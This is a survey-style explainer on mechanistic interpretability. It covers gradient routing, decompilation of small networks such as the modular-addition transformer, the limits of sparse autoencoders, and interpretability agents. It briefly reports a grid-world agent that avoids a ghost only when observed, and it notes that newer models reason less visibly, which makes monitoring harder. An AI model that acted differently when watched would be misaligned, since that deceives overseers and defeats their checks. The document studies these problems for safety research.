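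Cloud and colleagues restricted what a language model with 303 million parameters learned from the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, that entry was also aligned with words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not restricted learning from those words. Adding one number to the entry made the model write about California. They call this spread to related material absorption. Their explanation is that once the chosen region has learned something useful, it helps to predict related text too, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn.

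Absorption matters for removing capabilities because developers can rarely label all the relevant data. To test this, the researchers trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees. They added extra neurons, routed the forest stories to them during training, deleted the neurons and briefly retrained the model on other stories. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this method removed more of the ability than training from scratch without the labelled stories. An older method that gives each group of stories its own MLP failed when labels were incomplete, because the MLP for ordinary stories also learned from the unlabelled forest stories.

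When every forest story was labelled, leaving those stories out of training was the method most resistant to relearning. Gradient routing was then about as resistant as a conventional unlearning method, after the researchers adjusted for the general damage that routing did to the model. That damage is the main drawback of gradient routing. The model became worse at predicting the other stories, and its performance fell further as the researchers routed more data.

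The largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary text and 1.69 on hazardous biology text. A little retraining on ordinary text repaired most of this damage. After they had also retrained the model on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology text, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. This means the probability the model gave to the correct next token was about 17% lower on biology text and 3% lower on ordinary text, which is far from the complete loss of a capability. The effect on biology text was nearly as large when they left the 20 routed words out of the measurement, so the neurons held information about more than those words.

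Gradient routing can also separate behaviours in an agent that learns by trial and error. In a small grid world, an agent could walk to a diamond or a ghost, and the researchers wanted it to choose the diamond. They could see which one it reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell in advance which episodes those were. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid the ghost when watched and to go to it otherwise. Gradient routing trained one module on the observed visits to the diamond and another on the observed visits to the ghost. With 5% of the squares under observation, the diamond module alone did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much observation. This works only if one module can act sensibly without the other, which Cloud and colleagues do not expect to be true in general.

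The results are also sensitive to the choice of data, region and mask, which makes it hard to balance removing a capability against damaging others. Developers have to make those choices before training, so they must know by then which capability they will want to remove.

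## Which networks have been decompiled in full, and what did it take?

Researchers have come close to full decompilation only in small networks that perform a single task. The clearest success is a one-layer transformer that learned modular, or clock-face, addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out its algorithm by hand in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023).

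The network reads two numbers from 0 to 112, followed by an equals sign, and predicts the sum of the numbers modulo 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. It has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and its matrices hold about 227,000 weights. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and much later, after about 10,000 passes through them, began to answer the others correctly. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

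### Adding angles on a circle

The network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. It does this at several frequencies at once. For modulus $P$ and a whole number $k$, the frequency is $w_k = 2\pi k / P$, and the algorithm runs as follows:

1. The embedding matrix turns $a$ into $\cos\alpha$ and $\sin\alpha$, the coordinates of a point at angle $\alpha = w_k a$. It does the same for $b$, with the angle $\beta = w_k b$.
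2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two points with the identities

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

3. For every possible answer $c$, which sits at angle $\gamma = w_k c$, the output matrices compute

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$$

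4. The logit for $c$ is a weighted sum of these cosines over all the frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

With a modulus of 5, for example, 3 + 4 should give 2. At $k = 1$ each number is 72 degrees further round the circle than the last, so 3 sits at 216 degrees and 4 at 288. The first identity gives (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81, and the second gives 0.59. These are the coordinates of the point at 144 degrees, which is where 2 sits. The last two steps then score the five possible answers:

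| Answer *c* | Cosine at *k* = 1 | Cosine at *k* = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

The second frequency widens the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answers from 0.69 to 2.5. The extra frequencies matter far more with a modulus of 113. With $k = 1$ alone, the right answer would score 1 and the numbers next to it 0.998. The trained network uses five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When these are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

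### How much of the network the algorithm explains

The weights show this structure. When Nanda and colleagues split the embedding matrix into waves of different frequencies, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, and later parts of the network used five of those. The matrix that maps neurons to logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, the predicted sines and cosines of $a + b$ explained 93–98% of the variance in the neurons' activity.

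Most individual neurons also fit the account. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in each neuron's activation. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

Ablations supported the same conclusion. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activity made the network do worse than random guessing.

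Over all possible inputs, a weighted sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits. The other 5% and the remaining 79 neurons have no such description. The network does slightly better without the unexplained part, so Nanda and colleagues in effect recovered a cleaner program than the one it runs. That program explains why the network answers correctly but does not reproduce every logit. They don't report how many hours the work took, only that it required "significant amounts of manual effort".

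The explanation let the researchers see how the circuit formed, which accuracy scores had hidden. They measured how well the network performed with and without the five frequencies, and found that the circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The jump came when training removed the memorised answers.

### Which algorithm such networks learn

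Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same algorithm when they changed the modulus, the number of layers or the amount of training data. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports it in a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the idea from modular addition to other group operations, such as combining two shuffles of a deck of cards, using matrices in place of rotations.

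Researchers now call the method above the Clock. *The Clock and the Pizza*, a 2023 paper, described a different method, the Pizza, which networks learned under other training settings. The network adds the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The result points along the angle halfway between them, from which later steps can recover the sum. But it shrinks towards zero when the points are on opposite sides of the circle, so the network has to rely on other frequencies for those pairs. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, summarised the paper's conclusion as being that even simple problems can have "a surprising diversity of solutions".

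*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different networks all use one abstract algorithm. It also cites earlier findings that one-layer MLP networks use about half as many frequencies as the modulus, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113, whereas transformers use far fewer. The two positions are compatible if they describe the networks at different levels of detail. But a decompilation needs the finer level. Someone who assumed that a Pizza network used the Clock would predict its answers correctly, but not which pairs of numbers give it the weakest signal.

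### What a strict standard demands

Tests like these measure how closely a description fits a network, but they don't establish how close the fit must be to count as full understanding. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, set out a stricter standard in January 2026. For *AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of tiny networks published as test cases, an explanation must let researchers estimate a network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on sample inputs.

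ARC judges such an estimate in two ways. The more practical test is whether the estimate comes as close to the true accuracy as random testing would with the same amount of computing. The harder test, surprise accounting, counts the coincidences the explanation relies on, measured in bits. A yes-or-no check that could equally have gone either way adds one bit, and any accuracy left unexplained adds further bits. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it during training.

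The smallest network that ARC discusses in detail meets this standard. It is a recurrent network with two neurons and ten weights. It reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and gives the position of the second largest, which here is just the smaller one. ARC used its analysis to build a perfect version by hand. Its two neurons, $p$ and $q$, start at zero and change with each number $x_t$ as follows:

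$$p_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - p_t + q_t) \qquad q_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(p_t - q_t - x_t)$$

After both steps, the first neuron holds $x_1 - x_0$ if that is positive, and the second holds $x_0 - x_1$ if that is positive. For the inputs 3 and 1, the neurons go from (3, 0) to (0, 2). The second neuron is active, so the second number is the smaller.

The trained weights follow this pattern less exactly, and the network makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. To derive that rate from the weights, ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions, with the output a simple linear function within each. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights took 14 bits, and comparing coefficients in four of the regions took another 4. In the other two regions, a pair of coefficients had to agree to within one part in 2,048, which required 22 bits. The total of 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of information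 training had to supply.

### From an explanation to a proof

Proving how well a network performs is harder than estimating it, because the proof must hold even if every unexplained part of the network behaves as badly as possible. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to turn an explanation into such proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head, no MLP layer and 8,320 weights. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

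The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so if the two largest numbers are 21 and 20, they receive about 77% and 23% of the attention.

Each proof consists of a computation that turns the weights into a number, and a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues devised 102 versions that use the explanation to different degrees. Four of them show the trade-off between the length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee:

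| Proof | Unexplained numbers | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 1 billion | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct path separately | 16,000 | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on a number's size | 8,000 | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with shared variables bounded separately | 8,000 | 2 million | 34.9% |

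The first proof treats the network as a table with 64 logits for every sequence. The second uses the fact that if a network with this design is right on certain sequences that contain at most three different numbers, it's also right on sequences that mix them. This leaves at most about a million cases to check.

The third proof avoids listing even those cases. It bounds parts of the computation separately, which can make the guarantee much weaker. Suppose one part contributes $y$ to a logit and another contributes $-y$, where $y$ is either 0 or 10. Their sum is always 0, but adding the lowest value of each gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this error by moving most of what depends on the shared variable into one of the two terms. The last row of the table shows how much weaker the guarantee is without that step.

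Leftover noise in the weights is the main obstacle to short proofs. Suppose 100 unexplained terms each push a logit up or down by 1 at random. Together they will typically shift it by about 10, but a proof that doesn't track their signs has to allow for a shift of 100. The problem grows when a network multiplies several matrices together. In the model that Gross and colleagues studied, the scores that determine attention have one dominant direction, about 620 times as strong as the next, so the simple explanation is nearly exact. But when the researchers simplified each of the matrices behind those scores and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

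Multiplying out the matrices would show how the errors combine, but that requires the computation the short proof was meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors don't build up, and suggest settling for arguments about the typical case. A better explanation still helps, since proofs of the same length gave tighter guarantees for networks that fitted the simple account more closely. The proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights about the networks.

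### Automatic decompilers

Another group of researchers has tried to automate the work using RASP, a programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. One operation selects which positions to read and another combines their contents, as an attention head does. Others transform each position separately, as an MLP layer does. Gail Weiss and colleagues proposed RASP in 2021, and in 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, according to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024).

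Since Tracr compiles known programs into transformers, it can supply training examples for a decompiler. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled each into a transformer. They then trained another network, with a design adapted from the speech-to-text model Whisper, to recover the programs from the weights. On 1,000 new examples, it exactly reproduced 26% of the original programs, and 73% of its programs computed the same function as the original.

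This success depends on networks built to be readable. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), Tracr has to keep a program's variables at right angles to one another, so they don't overlap as they do in superposition. Compiled weights are also mostly zero, whereas ordinary training produces dense weights with little visible order. Thurnherr and Riesen report that their decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles. Even a correct program of 5 to 12 lines can take a person several minutes to understand.

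In 2023, Dan Friedman and colleagues instead constrained transformers during training so that they could convert them directly into programs. The weight-sparse transformers and the retrained InceptionV1 are also readable partly because of how researchers designed or trained them. Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary model, but the decomposed version loses some of the original's performance.

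Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from small transformers that they had trained in the normal way. Their method has two stages:

1. Rewrite the transformer as a program in a version of RASP, with a separate variable for each path that information can take through the layers. This is exact if a linear operation can replace layer normalisation, a step that rescales the activations.
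2. Remove every part of the program that makes little difference to the output, and replace the remaining matrices with simple operations from a library, such as "attend to the same token".

Before pruning, the program can be very long. For a transformer with four layers of four heads that finds the most frequent character in a string, it had 16,201,616 lines, which pruning reduced to three. The pruned program scores each character by how often it occurs and picks the one with the highest score. For "abbab", the scores are 0.4 for "a" and 0.6 for "b".

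Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program matched the network's output at every position that mattered in training. They succeeded on 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and on 9 of 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. These programs cover inputs of different lengths, whereas a circuit found by an ordinary search usually applies to one length or template.

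Not every line in the programs is readable. In the sorting program, one operation matched nothing in the library, so the researchers used a dozen sample inputs to work out that it turns a mixture of candidate numbers into a single choice. The 90% threshold also allows a program to be wrong on up to one input in ten.

The method succeeded only on networks that could handle strings longer than those in training. Huang and colleagues think the other networks rely on tangled rules of thumb, for which no short program exists. That may be true, but the method also failed on 5 of the 14 languages where the network did handle longer strings, in at least one case because of the assumption about layer normalisation. Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple program could describe a whole language model, although one might describe parts of it.

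### Small networks that resist

ARC's collection shows that a strict standard is hard to meet even for small networks. Its networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights, and the largest that ARC says it more or less fully understands has 32. That network finds the second largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. Even for this network, treating every region of inputs separately would have made the explanation too long, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to cover many regions at once. The resulting estimate of the network's accuracy was roughly as efficient as random testing.

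The next network that ARC studied closely has 16 neurons and 432 weights, and it finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC could describe five of the neurons. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. Others track the maximum with an earlier number left out. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest number.

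Using this principle, ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand that was 99% accurate. But ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its own design. Most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected, and the small errors in each description add up. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to match random testing in estimating this network's accuracy. Correctly describing what some of the neurons do does not meet that standard.

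Researchers usually choose the networks they decompile, and this may make the field look more successful than it is. Stephen Casper of MIT tried to correct for this in February 2023 by publishing two trained networks and challenging others to recover the secret rules used to label the training data. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both, spending about 24 working hours on each, plus a few days on further tests and writing up the results.

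The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. According to Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, the rule compared each image with one picture of a 1. Images very similar to the picture or very different from it went into one class, and the rest went into the other. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found 48 neurons that detect the picture, 31 that detect its negative and 121 that do nothing useful. When they swapped activations between images that their account treats as equivalent, 93–94% of the network's labels stayed the same. Casper called this a clear win, although he had published the picture as a hint, and one person had used it to find the rule without looking inside the network.

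The second network was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 into two classes with 98.6% accuracy. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that it adds up a learned value for each number, repeats this with a second set of values, and chooses one class only if both totals pass a threshold. The network kept about 94% of its performance when they randomised everything that should be irrelevant under this explanation. They did not recover the rule used to label the pairs, which combined several inequalities with the remainder when $x^{1.5}$, rounded down, is divided by 8. They argued that nobody could recover it, because the network had mostly memorised the pattern of labels and filled in the gaps.

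Casper accepted the solution with reservations. It didn't explain why the network's mistakes cluster near curved boundaries between the classes, even though the network had learned the irregular stripes from the remainder term well. The solvers also barely examined the attention heads, because fixing their attention at its average changed only about 7% of the answers. Another researcher later gave a different account, in which four of the 1,024 neurons match the network's answers on 98.7% of inputs by colouring in parts of each row of the pattern.

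| Network | Size | Reported effort | What the explanation covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 227,000 weights | "Significant" manual work | 95% of the variance in the logits |
| Largest of four numbers | 8,320 weights | 102 proof strategies | A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy without running every input |
| Compiled RASP programs | 8–42 matrices | 533,000 training examples | 73% of test programs |
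| Algorithms and formal languages | 1–4 layers | Automatic search, some inspection | At least 90% of inputs on 17 of 28 tasks |
| Second largest of two | 10 weights | Analysis by hand | The error rate, almost exactly |
| Second largest of three | 32 weights | Two sets of notes | The accuracy, about as efficiently as testing |
| Second largest of ten | 432 weights | "Substantial" | 5 of 16 neurons |
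| Digit challenge | 200 neurons in the layer studied | 24 hours, plus tests | 93–94% of labels |
| Number-pair challenge | 1,024 neurons | 24 hours, plus tests | About 94% of performance |

The standards in the last column differ, so the table doesn't rank the networks by difficulty. Nobody has shown, for example, that the account of modular addition would satisfy ARC. But a network's size is a poor guide to how fully it can be explained. The modular addition network and the one in the number-pair challenge are both one-layer transformers with the same 12,769 possible inputs. The first learned a regular rule that can be written in a few lines of trigonometry. If Heimersheim and Hobbhahn are right about the second, its weights contain no comparable rule, and Casper expects the same of many networks outside the laboratory.

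## Why does full decompilation get so hard in large models?

The modular addition network has about 227,000 weights. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model from 2022, has 70 billion, roughly 300,000 times as many. Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to explain, but larger networks tend to need longer descriptions, lose more performance when readable parts replace the original ones, act over more steps, and require more human work. These problems add to the worst-case difficulty of searching for circuits.

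### The length of the description

Unrelated facts can't be compressed the way the modular addition network can, where a few lines of trigonometry produce all 12,769 answers. Knowing that Lima is the capital of Peru doesn't help you work out the capital of Mongolia, so a complete description of a model that stores both facts has to include both. If a model stores ten million unrelated facts, a perfect decompilation needs at least ten million entries, however simple the rest of it is.

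*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a dictionary of 16 million features trained on the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4 at one layer. About 7% of the features were never active in a check of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 15 million. If each feature needed one line of description and a page held 40 lines, the description would fill about 370,000 pages. Someone who spent ten seconds on each line would need about 20 working years to read it. It would still cover only one layer and leave out how the features affect one another.

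The number of features found in GPT-4 depends on the dictionary size researchers choose, so it isn't a count of the model's concepts. But larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more features for the same quality of reconstruction, and bigger dictionaries need more training. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens rose roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65, so ten times as many features need about 4.5 times as many tokens. If each token also takes ten times as much computation, the total computation rises about 45-fold.

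Length may be the easiest of the four problems to tolerate. A very long description would still be useful if people could look up the part they needed, as they do with an encyclopedia. Length matters more when the aim is to discover capabilities that nobody has thought to look for, because then someone has to search the whole description.

### The performance a dictionary loses

To measure a dictionary's error, researchers replace the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the later layers continue from there. A common score is the proportion of the loss recovered:

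$$\text{recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{dict}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the intact model's loss, $L_{\text{dict}}$ is its loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss with the activations at that layer set to zero. The GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2%. However, zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that the denominator is very large, and even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues therefore also reported that training a model with the same loss as GPT-4 with the dictionary inserted would take 10% of the compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-4.

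An example with invented numbers shows how both figures can be true. Suppose the loss is 2.00 in the intact model, 2.24 with the dictionary and 12.00 with zeros. The proportion recovered is 1 − 0.24/10, or 97.6%. Suppose also that loss falls slowly as training compute $C$ grows, in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$. A loss of 2.24 then corresponds to a model trained with this fraction of the original compute:

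$$\left(\frac{2.24}{2.00}\right)^{-1/0.05} = 1.12^{-20} \approx 0.10$$

On this curve, lowering the loss by the last 0.24 took nine tenths of the training compute. A much weaker model already predicts grammar and common phrases well, so the improvement probably comes largely from rarer facts and harder inferences. A dictionary could lose many of these and still predict most ordinary text. Converting loss to compute is only approximate, because a reliable curve for models of the same kind is hard to obtain.

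Even the 10% figure overstates how well the model is understood. It uses the features' exact activations, and replacing those with predictions from written descriptions would probably lose more.

Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but only slowly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fitted the curve

$$\text{error} = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where an error of 1 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation, and $C$ is the compute spent on the dictionary as a fraction of GPT-4's training compute. If the curve holds that far, a dictionary that cost as much to train as GPT-4 itself would still have an error of about 0.15, and no amount of compute would bring it below 0.09. One possible reason is that activations contain noise or other structure that this kind of autoencoder can't capture. *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders* reports that larger autoencoders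 mostly struggle with the same contexts as smaller ones. It also finds that part of the error contains fewer features still to be learned, yet accounts for a proportional share of the added loss.

A full decompilation would have to replace every layer, so each layer would receive the errors of the layers before it. As a crude illustration, if each of Chinchilla's 80 layers preserved 98% of the information the next one needed, and the losses were independent, only 0.98<sup>80</sup>, or about 20%, would remain at the end. The real loss could be smaller if every dictionary missed the same information and later layers made little use of it. It could also be larger, because layers may react unpredictably to inputs unlike those they received in training. Attribution graphs avoid this build-up only because they include unexplained error terms.

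The 10% figure dates from 2024. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still cited it as an example of the problem and tried to reduce the loss by adapting the model to its autoencoder, so the dictionary then describes a slightly altered model. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that the error showed no signs of going away.

Newer methods that work without a dictionary of features have given mixed results. Parameter decomposition reduced a small language model's performance to the level it would reach with about 12% of its training, though the method covered every layer. Keeping only the experts' strongest neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did less damage. Tigges and colleagues measured a 2.9% rise in loss, which on the invented curve above would correspond to a model trained with about 56% of the compute. But the test kept the exact values of those activations,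 so it doesn't show how well the model would work if written descriptions replaced its neurons throughout.

### Decisions spread over thousands of steps

A circuit or an attribution graph usually explains how a model predicts one token. Current models may write thousands of tokens of reasoning, call tools such as a search engine, read the results and continue. At each step, software typically draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities and feeds it back in as input. If either of two continuations is likely at just 20 points in a run, there are about a million possible runs. Whether a model ignores an instruction may depend on a token drawn hundreds of steps earlier, or on an error message from a program outside the network.

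In principle, a complete description of one step also covers the model's behavior over many steps, just as source code determines what a program does at every step. But people who have the source code often still need to run the program to find out what it will do. Even after a perfect decompilation, much of the work of predicting the model's behavior would therefore remain. Nanda, Engels and colleagues list sampling, long interactions and tool use among their reasons for thinking that near-complete reverse engineering is still far out of reach. The experiments behind the GPT-4 dictionary used passages of only 64 tokens.

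Researchers can partly avoid this problem by reading a model's written reasoning, but this may be getting less reliable. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model writes out less of its reasoning, researchers have to explain more of each decision from its activations.

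### Human effort: multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to apply circuit analysis to a large model. It studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark with subjects ranging from school biology to professional accounting. The study covered only how the model finds the letter that matches the right answer, not how it works out which answer is right. Smaller models from the same family can't reliably pick the right letter. The version with 7 billion parameters chose it 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, while Chinchilla chose it 68% of the time.

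Existing methods located the relevant components fairly easily. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers. The researchers calculated how much each one directly raised the logit of the right letter compared with the other three, and averaged the results over 128 prompts. Thirty-two heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When they copied the outputs of these 45 components from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer. The 45 components are only the last stage of the circuit, and most of what feeds into them is still unknown.

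Explaining what the components do was harder. The researchers focused on "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and raise its logit. They compressed each head's queries and keys into three dimensions without harming performance, and guessed that these dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as "second".

They tested the guess by changing the prompts. Changing the punctuation between the options made no significant difference. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, the model itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads therefore seem to use both an item's place in the list and the particular letters A to D.

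Lieberum and colleagues also wrote a few lines of pseudocode for these heads, with variable names such as `item_nums`. The names are only roughly right, because they imply that the choice of labels makes no difference. A reader could not predict from the code what the heads would do with options labelled 1, 2, C and D. The researchers concluded that code may be good enough for a rough account of the circuit, but a more detailed one probably has to keep the original linear algebra.

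Interpreting circuits by hand is very labour intensive, even in weight-sparse transformers, which are designed to be readable. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand in these models, and they had chosen tasks that seemed simple. At that rate, one person working 250 days a year would need four years to explain a thousand simple behaviours. Each behaviour would probably take longer in an ordinary large model, and the Chinchilla study suggests that the explanations would be less complete.

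### Training models to be more readable

Smaller circuits should take less work to explain. Gao and colleagues compared a weight-sparse transformer with a dense one that predicted Python code about equally well. Across 20 simple tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Widening a sparse model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller.

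The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The researchers also struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They expect to make the method more efficient, but consider it infeasible for training a frontier model.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. Describing a model weight by weight is more precise, but it also makes the description longer. One line for each of 10 million weights would fill 250,000 pages.

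Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. In one test, they changed a signal in the sparse model from "double quote" to "single quote". When they translated this change into the dense model, that model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, and the translation between the models is approximate, so some of the error problem returns.

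### AI agents as interpretability researchers

AI agents could take over much of the manual work. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 84 small transformers trained to carry out known programs. The agent received each circuit's location, so it only had to explain the 163 components. For each one, it examined the activations, proposed a role, and wrote code to test the proposal by patching or ablation. If the test refuted the proposal, the agent could try again, up to three times in total. It then assigned each component to one of five types and described the whole task.

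| Model running the agent | Component types right | Description score (0–1) | Tasks right | Code runs without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components are of the same type and always guessing that type would score 44%. The descriptions are a stricter test, and none of their scores is above 0.59. The stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations. Most failures came later, when the agent designed an incomplete test or wrote code that didn't run.

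The agents often reached the right answer without good evidence for it. Skipping the tests lowered the share of tasks they described correctly by only 1 to 14 percentage points. The researchers also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without their fixed procedure. It identified the tasks just as well, but ran a causal experiment in only 15 cases. In four cases, it worked out the task from the examples without loading the transformer.

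Khan and colleagues then tested the agents on ten components that earlier researchers had linked to adding three numbers in Llama 3, an ordinary language model with 8 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight correctly and two partly, while GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had identified the most tasks in the small transformers, got only one right and seven wrong, often because it treated signals that only correlated with the answer as causes. An agent's success on small artificial circuits may therefore be a poor predictor of its success on real ones.

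*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations with six published circuit analyses, including the one of the name task in GPT-2 small. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, was competitive with the human experts but didn't consistently match them. Giving the same model a fixed set of experimental results in a single prompt worked about as well as letting it choose its own experiments.

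Agreement with published work is also an imperfect test. The model seemed to have memorised the findings for at least one task, and some of the experts' labels were doubtful. For example, researchers had labelled one head a "previous token head", but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, it gave most attention to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

Their agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. At that rate, explaining the 15 million active features in the GPT-4 dictionary would take about 210 million tool calls. That is far more than people could do by hand, but a large fleet of agents might manage it.

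Newer models have overtaken the ones in both studies, so coding errors are probably less common now, but the available tools may still limit what agents can do. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), current mechanistic tools give interpretability agents no clear gains. Its example is activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

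### Which costs would fall

| Cost | Weight-sparse training | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Shorter circuits, but just as many facts | Faster searching, but no shorter description |
| Lost performance | Less approximation, but far more compute for the same ability | Little direct effect |
| Many steps | Little effect | More runs to compare, but no simpler behaviour |
| Human effort | Less work per circuit | Potentially the largest saving |

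Weight-sparse training deals most directly with approximation error, because researchers can read the model's own weights instead of replacing its activations. Agents mainly save human labour, although people still have to check their explanations. Describing a dictionary more carefully won't help an agent recover information the dictionary has lost. An agent might do better with more readable parts, and Gao and colleagues suspect that the lack of such parts holds automated interpretability back.

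Capable models may also perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, more reliable agents and less compute-intensive sparse training might make a full description possible, but it would still be too complicated for a person to understand.

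## When is partial understanding enough?

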